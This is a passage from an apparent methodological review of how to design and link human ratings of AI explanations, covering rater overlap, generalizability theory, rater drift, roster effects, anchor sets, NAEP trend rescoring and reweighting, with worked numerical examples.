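The evidence on overlap comes from tests of people, and much of it is simulated. Linacre (1997), in *Judging Plans and Facets*, starts from a complete set of 1,152 ratings, in which 12 judges each scored three essays from each of 32 people. He shows that a plan with 180 ratings can still connect everything, and so can one with 96, in which only one judge scores each essay. The 96 ratings are enough because each person's three essays go to different judges, so the person connects those judges, assuming that the person is equally able in all three essays. An explanation with a single rating can't connect raters by itself, so the equivalent would be to let the explanation method connect them, assuming that its explanations are equally good apart from chance.

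A connected design can still be very imprecise. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters formed a large ring. Each scored four music clips, two shared with the previous rater and two with the next. Suppose each rater gave one score per clip, and two raters' scores for the same clip differed with a standard deviation of 1.0. The standard error of the difference in severity would be about 0.7 points for neighbours but about 3.5 for raters on opposite sides of the ring, because every step between them adds error. The real raters answered several questions per clip, which would reduce both figures. If all 99 had scored the same two clips plus two of their own, the standard error would be about 0.7 for any pair, without any extra scoring.

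DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, likewise recommend a common set for all raters when most of the work gets only one rating. When every examinee had two raters, standard errors were smaller, and the pattern of sharing made little difference. Sharing many examinees with two partners was slightly better than sharing one with each of many partners. This is surprising given the ring, but if these are the standard errors that Facets prints, they may leave out the error that builds up along a chain, since even complete disconnection does not affect them.

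Linacre has suggested one rule of thumb, that linking ratings can make up as little as 7% of the data, but precision depends on the number of shared explanations, not their percentage. With the paired differences assumed earlier, sharing 7% of the explanations gives a standard error of 0.38 if there are 100 explanations (7 shared) and 0.08 if there are 2,000 (140 shared).

Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated tests linked by shared raters and shared tasks. When every rater scored everything and only the examinees' average ability differed between tests, three shared elements were enough, such as one rater and two tasks. About six were needed when 80% of the scores were missing, and ten to twelve with 1,000 examinees and 20 raters. Uto counted the links as enough if linking added little to the error that the sparse data would cause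 anyway. The permitted error rose from about 0.14 logits with complete data to about 0.4 with 90% missing, so the larger tests were held to a looser standard.

Two other studies seem to disagree about small links. *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018) used simulations and found that the size of the link barely affected estimates for examinees but had more effect on estimates for raters. Results based on three, six or eight shared performances correlated at 0.99 or higher. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns on the stability* (Yeates, McCray and colleagues, 2022) used real scores from a medical exam in which eight separate groups of examiners assessed 113 students. Up to four videos of student performances per exam task connected the groups. The researchers deleted some of the video scores, recalculated how much the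 model adjusted each student's score, and compared the new adjustments with those based on all four videos.

| Videos used | Median correlation with adjustments from all four | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.36 to 0.91 |

These figures are inflated because the smaller sets are part of the full set. When Yeates and colleagues compared adjustments based on non-overlapping pairs of videos, the median correlation was only 0.58. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, adjustments based on four videos would correlate at about 0.73 with adjustments based on four others.

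The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Wind and Jones correlated final estimates, which share most of their data, while Yeates and colleagues correlated only the adjustments. Suppose raw scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and adjustments have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated to the raw scores. Two sets of adjustments that correlate at 0.58 would then give final scores that correlate at 0.98. The order of individual explanations may therefore be stable even when the correction between two pools is not, but comparing the pools' averages depends on that correction.

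The choice of shared material also matters. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford and Wolfe (2000) had all the raters in a spoken-English test session score six benchmark tapes. Any subset of the tapes was enough for a minimal connection, but high-scoring tapes gave the most stable links and low-scoring ones the least stable. The advantage of high-scoring material may not carry over to explanations if every rater gives the best ones the top score. In *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*, Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) recommend a large set that covers the whole scale, which seems safer. They also found that scores from automated scoring engines do not connect human raters adequately, so researchers who have one AI judge score every explanation should not assume that this puts their human raters on a common scale.

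### More raters or more explanations

Researchers use *generalizability theory* to divide the variation in scores among its sources, such as explanations, raters and the interactions between them, and to predict how reliable an average would be with more raters or explanations. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* explains that they first have to decide which observations they would accept as substitutes for the ones they have. Raters are a *random* facet if any crowd worker would do, and differences between them then count as error. If only the opinions of three particular auditors matter, raters are a *fixed* facet.

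*On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* applies the theory to two creativity tests, one about unusual uses for objects and one about the consequences of imaginary events. Three crowd workers scored the answers to two prompts in each test. The study reports two coefficients, both with a maximum of 1. The *relative* coefficient measures how well the scores rank people, so severity doesn't count as error. The *absolute* coefficient also treats severity and prompt difficulty as error. The first row below gives the reported values, and the other two rows follow from the published variances.

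| Design | Uses: relative | Uses: absolute | Consequences: relative | Consequences: absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, 2 prompts | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 6 raters, 2 prompts | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 3 raters, 4 prompts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

For ranking people, doubling the prompts helps much more than doubling the raters. On the uses test, even an unlimited number of raters would raise the relative coefficient to only 0.71, because people who did well on one prompt often did worse on the other. The exception is the absolute coefficient for the consequences test, where doubling the raters helped more because they differed so much in severity.

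The same reversal can occur with explanations. Suppose five raters each score the same 20 explanations from each method, with the variances from the earlier examples (0.25 between a method's explanations, 0.15 for severity and 0.5 for noise). When methods are compared within the study, severity cancels and the standard error of a method's mean is 0.13. Doubling the explanations reduces it to 0.09, while doubling the raters reduces it only to 0.12. When the mean is compared with one from another study, severity no longer cancels and the standard error is 0.22. Doubling the raters then reduces it to 0.17, while doubling the explanations reduces it only to 0.20. This assumes that both studies recruit raters from the same pool.

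Estimating these variances requires several ratings for some explanations. In the Gated study, each feature's single rating combines the feature's quality, the rater's particular opinion of it and random noise. If all the raters had also judged the same 20 features, the researchers could have separated lasting differences between features from disagreement between raters and estimated each rater's severity more directly.

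Generalizability theory estimates how much raters vary, but it is less suited to identifying which ones are unusual. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) found in simulations with sparse data that both generalizability theory and the many-facet Rasch model provided information about rating quality, but that the Rasch model revealed centrality and bias more readily.

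## How rating standards change over time

Overlapping ratings allow a fair comparison of raters who score during the same period. Comparing this year's explanations with last year's also requires raters' standards to stay the same between rounds, but those standards often change. Evidence of this change comes from educational testing and recent studies of other material, including an AI job interviewer and AI-generated research ideas.

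Researchers use *drift* in different senses. Quellmalz (1980), in *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, reserved "rater drift" for a rater's gradual departure from shared criteria within one scoring session, and called differences between sessions "scale instability". Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, used "rater drift" for changes between test administrations. The term "scale drift" covers both kinds of change.

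### Four reasons why an average can move

In the earlier example, the average fell from 4.0 for last year's model to 3.6 for this year's. The explanations may have become worse, one rater may have become stricter, the roster may have changed so that strict raters do more of the scoring, or all the raters may have become stricter. The table shows what each cause would look like if several raters took part in both years.

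| What happened | Returning raters' own averages | Differences between returning raters | Last year's explanations, if scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations became worse | All fall | Same | Same scores |
| One rater became stricter | One falls | Different | Lower scores from that rater |
| Strict raters did more of the scoring | Same | Same | Lower average |
| All raters became stricter | All fall | Same | Lower scores from everyone |

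Ordinary scores are enough to identify a change in the rater roster or a single rater who has moved away from the others. But they can't distinguish worse explanations from a shared rise in strictness, because both lower the scores for new work in the same way. Only having raters score last year's explanations again can separate the two, since those scores will fall if the raters have become stricter.

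The many-facet Rasch model also cannot separate a change in explanation quality from a change in rater severity. As with two unconnected rater pools, adding a constant c to the quality of every explanation in the second year and to the severity of every rater in that year changes none of the predicted scores. Returning raters don't solve the problem, because their severity in the second year is a new unknown. An analyst who assumes that they kept their old standards is setting c to zero. Checking that assumption requires an independent measure of quality or material that has not changed, so testing programmes have current raters rescore old answers. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes this practice.

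A whole group's standards could shift at once if raters discuss difficult cases, receive new instructions or get used to better explanations elsewhere. The mix of material may also matter. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues had two researchers judge whether each of 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in scientific papers was annoying. They kept some older papers in the second batch because the share of a category in a sample can change how readily people apply it. If raters of explanations begin to penalise small faults once serious ones have become rare, the average rating could stay at 4.0 while the explanations improve.

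Individual raters can also change by doing the work. One of the two researchers reported that reading so many examples had made them better at spotting some uses. To measure such changes, Zamaraeva and colleagues took 40 items that each person had labelled early in a batch and showed them again later under new identifiers.

### What a roster change can hide

Let s_rt be rater r's share of the scores in round t, and let ρ_r be that rater's severity in points. The average score in a round is then

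mean score = mean quality − Σ s_rt × ρ_r + noise,

where the sum runs over the raters. If severities stay constant, subtracting the first round from the second gives

change in mean score = change in mean quality − Σ (s_r2 − s_r1) × ρ_r + noise.

The sum in this equation is the *roster term*. It works like the severity term in the comparison of two systems, so it is zero if every rater keeps the same share of the work. It is also zero if all raters are equally strict, because the changes in their shares add up to zero. If one rater scored everything last year and a colleague who is 0.8 points stricter does half the scoring this year, the roster term is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which would lower an average of 4.0 to 3.6 without any change in the explanations.

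If raters also drift, the equation needs another term:

change in mean score = change in mean quality − roster term − Σ s_r2 × (ρ_r2 − ρ_r1) + noise.

The roster term now uses first-round severities, and the new sum adds each rater's drift, weighted by that rater's share in the second round. If every rater becomes c points stricter, this sum equals c regardless of their shares.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, describe a case in which a roster change hid an apparent improvement. They studied an AI agent that conducts voice and video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches on nine criteria, such as latency, speech pacing and coherence. The researchers combined the criteria into one index.

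Reviewer A scored alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring roughly half of each batch. A third reviewer scored part of one batch. In the batches A and B shared, B's average on the index was 0.79 standard deviations below A's. This is a good estimate of the difference in severity if neither reviewer tended to get the harder interviews.

The roster change had a large effect on the trend. In the batch of 10 August, Reviewer B supplied 112 of the 260 scores, or 43%. B had supplied none on 9 May, so the roster term between those dates was 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34. The raw average rose by 0.13 standard deviations, while the adjusted average rose by 0.48. Over the whole period, the raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month and the adjusted trend was 0.102. Reviewer A's scores alone gave a trend of 0.124, so the improvement does not depend on how the researchers adjusted B's scores.

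The gap between the reviewers depended heavily on the criterion. B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and the two largely agreed on whether the video froze. B reported critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with 5.0% for A. Zhang and Esposito suggest that reviewers differ most when they judge a matter of degree, such as whether a pause is too long, and least when they record an event.

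Two main reviewers and nine criteria are too few to establish a general rule, but the suggestion is plausible and would matter for explanations. Clarity, completeness and usefulness are matters of degree, so a change of raters could affect their scores more than a check for factual mistakes. A single correction for each rater would also be risky. At the August shares, B's arrival alone would have lowered the raw latency score by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the firm might have sent its engineers to fix latency that had not worsened.

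The adjusted trend still depends on the two reviewers' standards not having drifted together. Reviewer A's separate trend cannot test this, because any shared drift would affect A's scores too. The gap between the reviewers shows only their drift relative to each other. It grew from 0.53 standard deviations in the batch of 1 June to 0.90 in the batch of 29 June, and a statistical test rejected a constant gap over the nine shared batches (p = 0.015). Relative drift of up to 0.37 within four weeks is substantial compared with the smoothed index's rise of 0.53 over the whole period.

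The timing of the improvement is another reason for caution. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, just after B joined and seven weeks after the last update to the agent. Zhang and Esposito mention a delayed effect of that update, an unrecorded change to the system and a different mix of interviews as possible causes. A may also have begun to apply the criteria differently once a colleague was scoring the same batches. The adjusted scores are on A's scale, so if A became more lenient, the interviewer would appear to have improved.

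The researchers have some evidence that does not depend on the reviewers. From May to September, support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This makes it more likely that the improvement was real, but it can't show how much of the rise in the index came from the AI agent.

Zhang and Esposito argue that a new version of an AI judge should count as a new rater. Replacing the judge between two rounds then amounts to replacing every rater. Unless both versions score some of the same explanations, the effect on scores can hide a change in quality or be mistaken for one.

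### One unchanged idea in two rounds

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two waves, with a median gap of 23 days. In each wave, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one control idea from a recent paper in their field. Each participant's control idea was the same in both waves, but participants did not know that an idea would return. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight narrower criteria.

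After the first wave, the team adjusted an AI evaluator to match the human ratings, then used it to choose each participant's six AI ideas for the second wave from the same pool of 100 candidates as before. If the adjustment had worked, the second set should have received higher scores.

| | Change in overall score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, raw | +0.29 | Not given |
| Control idea | +0.44 | −0.12 to 1.01 |
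| AI ideas, corrected | −0.16 | −0.77 to 0.45 |

Raw scores for the AI ideas rose, but scores for the unchanged control rose even more. When the researchers subtracted each participant's change on the control from that participant's change on the AI ideas, the average gain disappeared. They concluded that human standards had drifted and that the apparent improvement did not last.

The study gives only weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion, that the participants had become more lenient. The control's rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.12) and could easily have been chance. The corrected interval includes zero, so there is good reason to treat the improvement as unproven, but it also includes the whole raw gain of 0.29.

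The published figures contain another clue. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas in the second wave had already appeared in the first, so participants rated these ideas twice as well. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at ideas that appeared in one wave, the raw gain was 0.57. If the overlap was similar for everyone, the average change x for the repeated AI ideas must roughly satisfy

0.29 = 0.46x + 0.54 × 0.57,

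which puts x close to zero. A general increase in leniency should have raised those scores too. The calculation is rough, and some of the repeated ideas may have been chosen again partly because of lucky first scores, which would pull their second scores down. But there were about 175 repeated AI ideas against 63 controls, so a direct analysis of them could provide better evidence about drift than the controls do.

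Individual judgments were unstable whether or not the average changed. The absolute-agreement ICC between a person's two overall scores for the control was 0.59, and the researchers estimated that a person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to clearly exceed ordinary noise. Of the eight criteria, people rated clarity least consistently (weighted kappa 0.28, interval 0.02 to 0.54), though a low kappa can partly reflect scores that hardly vary. Many studies of explanations also measure clarity.

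The relative importance of the criteria did not change significantly. The researchers also found no significant effect of the time between waves, the time of day, the idea's position in the survey or the quality of the ideas before it. They suggest that participants may have become more familiar with the questions, adjusted their expectations after seeing AI ideas, or changed their views of their field. If their views of the field changed, the second score may be better informed than the first, and it would be a mistake to treat the change as an error. For a comparison over time, the researchers would still need to separate this change in scoring from any change in the ideas.

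### Drift in educational testing

Testing specialists have found that even trained raters' standards are unstable. Park summarises several studies that used the many-facet Rasch model. Lunz and Stahl (1990) found significant instability in two of three grading periods for essays and oral exams. Myford (1991) found changes over a month of rating dramatic performances, regardless of the raters' expertise. Congdon and McQueen (2000) found that severity differed from day to day over seven days of marking a large test.

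Raters sometimes become more alike in severity over time. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of raters scoring an essay in California's Golden State Examination in five successive periods, and found that the raters drifted towards the mean. The researchers also gave feedback to the "table leaders" who supervised the raters. The planned comparison with a control condition failed, probably because the two conditions became mixed at the level of the table leaders. The study therefore can't show whether feedback reduces drift.

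When raters converge, agreement statistics improve, but this doesn't show that their shared standard stayed the same. Two raters who agree more closely in June than in May may both have become stricter.

*Trends in Classroom Observation Scores* (Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey, 2015) analysed ratings of lessons taught by 458 middle school teachers. The observers' severity changed a great deal during their first days of scoring and continued to change over nearly two years, without settling at a common level. Changes in the quality of teaching were small by comparison. A project that hires new raters for each round of explanation ratings may therefore collect many of its scores when standards are least stable.

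Drift can have very little practical effect. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), Measurement Incorporated summarises research by its staff on a school testing programme in several US states. They compared raters' scores from 2016 to 2018 with expert scores for benchmark answers, which let them detect drift shared by all the raters. Standards in mathematics were relatively stable. Raters became slightly more severe on short English answers, while on essays they became slightly more severe or moderately more lenient, depending on the trait. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

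That is under 0.25% of the range, but drift may affect ratings of explanations more. Some of the changes in the testing programme went in opposite directions and could offset each other, because each final score combined answers to many questions. A study of explanations often reports the average for a single criterion, so a shift on that criterion changes the result directly. The testing programme also had expert-scored benchmarks for checking its raters. Its results show that a well-monitored programme can keep drift small, but they may not apply to a study that doesn't monitor drift.

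Changes in severity may also be less harmful than changes in how well raters distinguish good work from bad. Park simulated both and measured how accurately a statistical model could sort essays into the right categories. Severity drift had a minimal effect, while changes in discrimination mattered more. This makes sense because a model that estimates each rater's standards can compensate for a consistently strict rater but can't recover distinctions the rater failed to make. Severity drift can still distort comparisons of raw averages.

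### Models in which severity changes

The simplest extension of the many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a separate severity ρ_t for each period t:

log(P_k / P_(k-1)) = θ − δ − ρ_t − τ_k.

Estimating a rater's severity separately for each period places no restriction on how the rater changes, but it needs a lot of data. Linacre suggests 30 observations per estimate, so five periods would require 150 scores from every rater. A straight line, ρ_t = a + bt, needs only two parameters per rater. It works for a rater who slowly becomes stricter but would misrepresent one whose standards changed suddenly after a training session.

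A *random walk* model assumes that a rater's severity this month equals last month's severity plus a random step, so the estimate for each month draws on the months around it. Suppose last month's estimate was 0.2 with an error variance of 0.05, and the monthly steps have a variance of 0.02. Before we see any new scores, our best guess for this month is still 0.2, but its variance rises to 0.07. If this month's scores alone give an estimate of 0.6, also with a variance of 0.07, the two values get equal weight and the new estimate is 0.4. One unusual month therefore has less influence, but the estimates also take longer to reflect a real jump in severity.

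Zhang and Esposito modeled the AI interviewer's quality as a random walk and kept each reviewer's severity constant. Letting severity vary as well would not have identified drift shared by all reviewers, because analysts would still need a rule to fix the scale. If they set average severity to zero in every period, they attribute any shared drift to the explanations. A Bayesian model may estimate shared drift without such a rule, but its priors will largely determine the estimate.

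Standards can also change from one case to the next. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, let the quality of the previous case affect how severely a rater scores the current one. In simplified form,

current severity = usual severity + β × quality of previous case + random variation.

A rater with a positive β (beta) is stricter after seeing a good explanation. With β = 0.2, the rater is 0.4 logits more severe after an excellent explanation (θ = 2) and 0.4 logits more lenient after a poor one (θ = −2). Each rater has their own β, which can be negative. The model also includes a curve for how sharply raters distinguish between cases as they gain practice or become tired.

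Mignemi and colleagues tested the model on data from 100 people who had each rated ten odours on how pleasant, warm, familiar and edible they were. The researchers compared models using WAIC, an estimate of how well a model would predict new data, where lower values are better.

| Model | WAIC |
|---|---|
| Fixed rater and criterion effects | 11,158.7 |
| Adds a rater's particular reaction to each odour, and differences between odours on each criterion | 9,659.8 |
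| Also adds the previous odour and practice | 9,646.0 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the terms for particular odours, and the order of the odours added little. Changing only the assumed distribution of odour quality moved the last figure by 10 to 22 points, about as much as the order effects. Some raters had estimated β values beyond 1 or −1, but even their 95% intervals included zero. With ten odours per person, each β was estimated from only nine transitions.

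The evidence for a practice effect was clearer. Relative discrimination rose from about 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 by the eighth or ninth, and the 95% interval for the first did not overlap with those for the seventh and eighth. Raters may likewise need practice before their scores distinguish well between good and bad explanations.

If the quality of the previous case does matter, it could distort comparisons between years. Suppose raters score each year's explanations in a separate session. The previous explanation then comes from the same year as the current one, so when average quality rises by one logit, average severity rises by β logits. The apparent improvement is only

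1 − β

logits, or 0.8 if β is 0.2. Every rater with a positive β would become stricter in the better year, which produces exactly the kind of shared shift that ordinary ratings can't reveal. If raters instead score both years' explanations in one session and in random order, explanations from each year follow good and bad ones equally often, so the effect cancels out of the comparison.

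## Anchor sets, rescoring and linking

Scoring two years' explanations in one mixed session allows a clean comparison, but it doesn't show how this year's scores relate to an average that a developer has already published. For that, the developer has to convert the new scores to the old scale. Most conversions rely on *anchor explanations*, which are fixed explanations that other raters score, or that the same raters score again later. (They have nothing to do with the psychological "anchoring effect".)

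### Equating, linking and prediction

Testing specialists distinguish several ways of relating two sets of scores. *Equating* makes the scores interchangeable, so that after conversion a 4.1 from one study means the same as a 4.1 from the other. *Linking*, in its weaker sense, puts the scores on a common scale without guaranteeing that they are interchangeable. *Prediction* only gives the best guess of one score from another.

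Two sets of scores can be equated only if they measure the same construct and are about equally reliable. Converting a score and then converting it back must return the original. The conversion must also be the same for every kind of explanation. If experts are 0.3 points stricter than novices about feature labels but 0.9 points stricter about rationales, no single conversion can make their scores interchangeable.

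Linking still requires the two studies to measure much the same thing, but their scores need not be equally reliable. Linked scores are safest for averages and for explanations that resemble the anchors. Linking is usually the most that is possible between studies of AI explanations, since they tend to word their questions differently and use small panels.

Prediction requires only a correlation, but an equation that predicts experts' scores from novices' scores can't be reversed to predict novices' scores from experts'. Suppose novices' scores average 4.0 and experts' scores average 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.5. A link that matches the averages pairs a novice score of 4.5 with an expert score of 4.0, whichever we start from. The best prediction of the experts' score is only 3.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, because part of the novices' above-average score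 was noise or a matter of taste. An expert score of 3.75, in turn, predicts a novice score of 4.13, not 4.5. Predicted scores bunch around the average, so treating them as real expert scores would understate the differences between explanations.

### Common raters and common explanations

Raters who score two sets of explanations can link them if the raters' standards stay the same. Explanations scored by two rater pools can link the pools if both saw the same text and the same evidence about the model. Both methods work within a study or across studies. Shared explanations are safer for linking ratings from different years, because stored explanations stay the same while raters' standards may change.

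The simplest conversion adds a constant equal to the average difference between the two pools' results for the anchors. Suppose we fit a separate rater model to each pool's ratings and get the following quality estimates, in logits, for four anchors.

| | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | Anchor 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Pool 2 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
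| Pool 2 plus 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Adding 0.75 makes the means equal, but pool 2's estimates are still only half as spread out. The *mean and sigma method* also matches the spread:

converted estimate = A × estimate + K,

where A is pool 1's standard deviation on the anchors divided by pool 2's, and K is pool 1's mean minus A times pool 2's mean. Here A is 2 and K is 0.50 − 2 × (−0.25) = 1, which reproduces pool 1's estimates exactly. The choice matters most for explanations far from the average. A new explanation that pool 2 places at 1.0 becomes 1.75 with the constant but 3.0 with the mean and sigma method.

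The raters' parameters have to be converted too. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, apply the same A and K to severities, multiply the thresholds by A and divide the raters' consistency parameters by A. In the basic many-facet Rasch model, all raters respond equally sharply to quality, so only the origin of the scale is unknown and adding a constant should be enough. A large difference in spread suggests that this assumption is wrong for one of the pools.

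Estimating a spread from a few anchors is risky. Uto and Aramaki split a set of student essays in eight ways into two groups with no shared students or raters, then tried to link the groups with the mean and sigma method. The typical error in students' estimated ability averaged about 0.65 without a link, 0.47 with five shared students and 0.37 with ten, on a scale where abilities had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. In one of the eight cases, linking through five students gave a larger error than not linking (0.50 against 0.46).

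Researchers should also inspect the anchors one by one. If nine anchors differ by about half a point and the tenth differs by two, the tenth may have a display error or ambiguous wording, and dropping it is reasonable. But dropping anchors until the rest agree can hide real drift. For example, if raters have become stricter only about long explanations, the anchors that look odd will all be long, and dropping them would remove the evidence of the change.

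### Trend rescoring in the US national assessment

The longest practical experience with anchors of this kind comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), run by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). NAEP tests samples of US pupils and repeats some questions over the years to track trends. In reading alone, 231 scorers marked about 1.5 million written answers in 2022.

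NAEP uses two kinds of repeated scoring. Within the same year, NCES has a second scorer mark a random share of the answers, about 5% in large assessments and 25% in small ones. For *trend rescoring*, its software gives current scorers answers from an earlier assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones. The two scorings can be eight years apart, as in NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, which covers reading answers that nine-year-olds gave in 2012 and scorers marked again in 2020.

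The second scores provide a baseline, because two scorers in the same year sometimes disagree. NCES wants exact agreement across years to be within 8 percentage points of agreement within the earlier year for questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percentage points for questions worth four to six.

Agreement rates alone can miss drift. Suppose two scorers agreed on 80% of answers in the first year, with the second scorer one point higher on 10% and one point lower on 10%. New scorers then rescore the answers, matching the old scores 80% of the time and scoring one point lower the other 20%. Agreement is still 80%, but the average has fallen by 0.2 points.

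An older NAEP procedure also tested whether the average score had shifted. According to NCES's *t statistics*, supervisors divided the mean difference between new and old scores by its standard error, and scorers had to stop if the result was outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5. They then usually discussed more answers or trained again before continuing. The range was so narrow that, when samples were large, about 15% of acceptable differences would trigger a false alarm. The aim was to bring scorers back to the old standard so that nobody had to adjust their scores afterwards. Researchers studying AI explanations could do the same by checking anchors during scoring instead of at the end.

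Sometimes lost comparability cannot be restored. NAEP has no cross-year reliability results for the 2008 arts assessment, because scoring procedures had changed, or for the 2011 writing assessment, which pupils took on computers for the first time. NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* attributes a significant difference in scorer agreement between 2002 and 2007 mainly to changes in procedure. In 2002, scorers often discussed difficult answers in pairs or groups, but in 2007 everyone scored alone. A developer who lets raters confer one year and has them work alone the next may also lose comparability.

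### Separating a change in raters from a change in explanations

Rescoring can also show how much of a change in the average score comes from the raters and how much from the work they score. In a multiple-choice test, a repeated question is equally hard in both years, so a change in the results reflects the students. Tate (1999), in *A cautionary note on IRT-based linking of tests with polytomous items*, argued that this logic needs to be modified for questions with several score levels. When people do the scoring, a question's apparent difficulty depends partly on their severity, so stricter raters make the question look harder and can make students look less able.

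In Tate's method, the second year's raters rescore work from the first year. The running example, in which the average fell from 4.0 to 3.6, illustrates this.

| Raters | Explanations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | Last year's | 4.0 |
| This year's | Last year's | 3.7 |
| This year's | This year's | 3.6 |

The first two rows involve the same explanations, so the fall of 0.3 is due to the raters. The last two involve the same raters, so the fall of 0.1 is due to the explanations. In a full analysis, analysts take the same steps within a statistical model. They use the rescored work to estimate each question's difficulty under the new raters, then use those estimates to place the new students on the old scale.

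The method gives an imprecise estimate when the sample is small. If this year's raters rescore 100 explanations, and the differences between new and old scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, the estimate of the raters' contribution has a standard error of 0.10. Its 95% range is roughly −0.5 to −0.1, so the change in the explanations themselves may be anywhere from 0.3 points worse to 0.1 points better. The method also assumes that this year's raters are equally strict with old and new explanations. That may be false if they can recognise the old ones, for example from the name of a superseded model.

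In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues tried the approach on a US state's reading and writing tests, with about 1,200 students in the first year and 2,000 in the second. For writing, adjusting for the raters shifted the results significantly and changed some students' proficiency levels. The raters were not consistently stricter or more lenient across grades and subjects, so a developer shouldn't use drift measured on one criterion, such as clarity, to correct scores on another.

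### How the choice of papers can create false drift

All of this depends on which old work the raters rescore. Rescoring equal numbers from each old score category can make scoring appear to have drifted when it hasn't, even though the sample covers the whole scale. Researchers at ETS, a US testing organisation, analysed this problem in two reports. An invented example shows how it arises.

Suppose equally strict raters scored 1,000 explanations twice last year on a three-point scale.

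| First score | Explanations | Second score 1 | Second score 2 | Second score 3 | Mean second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 300 | 40 | 120 | 140 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 600 | 20 | 140 | 440 | 2.70 |

Both rounds have 100 scores of 1, 300 of 2 and 600 of 3, so the average is 2.5 each time, but individual explanations still get different scores in the two rounds. Some got a 1 in the first round by chance, and these tend to score higher the second time, just as those that got a 3 by chance tend to score lower. This is *regression to the mean*, and in the full set the rises and falls cancel out.

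If standards stay the same, so that this year's scores behave like the second scores in the table, the outcome of a rescoring study still depends on the sample.

| Sample of old explanations | Old mean | New mean | Apparent drift | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the old scores | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 | 60% |
| Half proportional, half equal | 2.25 | 2.39 | +0.14 | 56% |
| Equal numbers per score | 2.00 | 2.28 | +0.28 | 51% |

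Equal sampling includes too many low-scoring explanations, whose scores tend to rise on rescoring, so the raters seem to have become more lenient. With 100 explanations per category, the paired t-statistic is about 6, far outside NAEP's old limits, and a larger sample would increase it without correcting the error. Agreement also falls by 9 percentage points, enough to exceed NAEP's current tolerance for a three-point question.

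Ratings of explanations often bunch near the top, so equal sampling will usually make raters seem to have become more lenient when they haven't. A developer who corrected for this would subtract 0.28 points from this year's scores and report a decline that never happened. If the raters had actually become about 0.28 points stricter, the two effects would roughly cancel, and the developer would find no drift and wrongly attribute the lower scores to worse explanations.

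Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, showed by direct calculation that both exact agreement and the t-statistic can mislead in this way. Donoghue and Sgammato then simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions such as sample size, sampling plan and true drift. The paired t-test controlled false alarms only when the sample matched the distribution of the old scores. Equal sampling inflated them greatly, and a half-and-half plan usually inflated them less. NAEP uses a mixed plan, partly because a proportional sample may contain too few answers with rare scores to show where scorers are misapplying the guide.

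*Reweighting* corrects the average. The analyst takes the mean new score within each old category and weights it by that category's share of the original scores. In the example, this gives

0.1 × 1.80 + 0.3 × 2.33 + 0.6 × 2.70 = 2.50,

so the false drift disappears. Donoghue and colleagues warn that reweighting gives the statistics the right expected values but does not guarantee that the usual significance tests are valid. The standard error has to reflect the sampling plan:

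√(Σ w_k² × s_k² / n_k),

where w_k is the share of category k in the original scores, s_k² is the variance of the new scores within it and n_k is the number rescored. This is 0.039 in the example if we treat the old average as known, while the ordinary paired formula gives 0.046.

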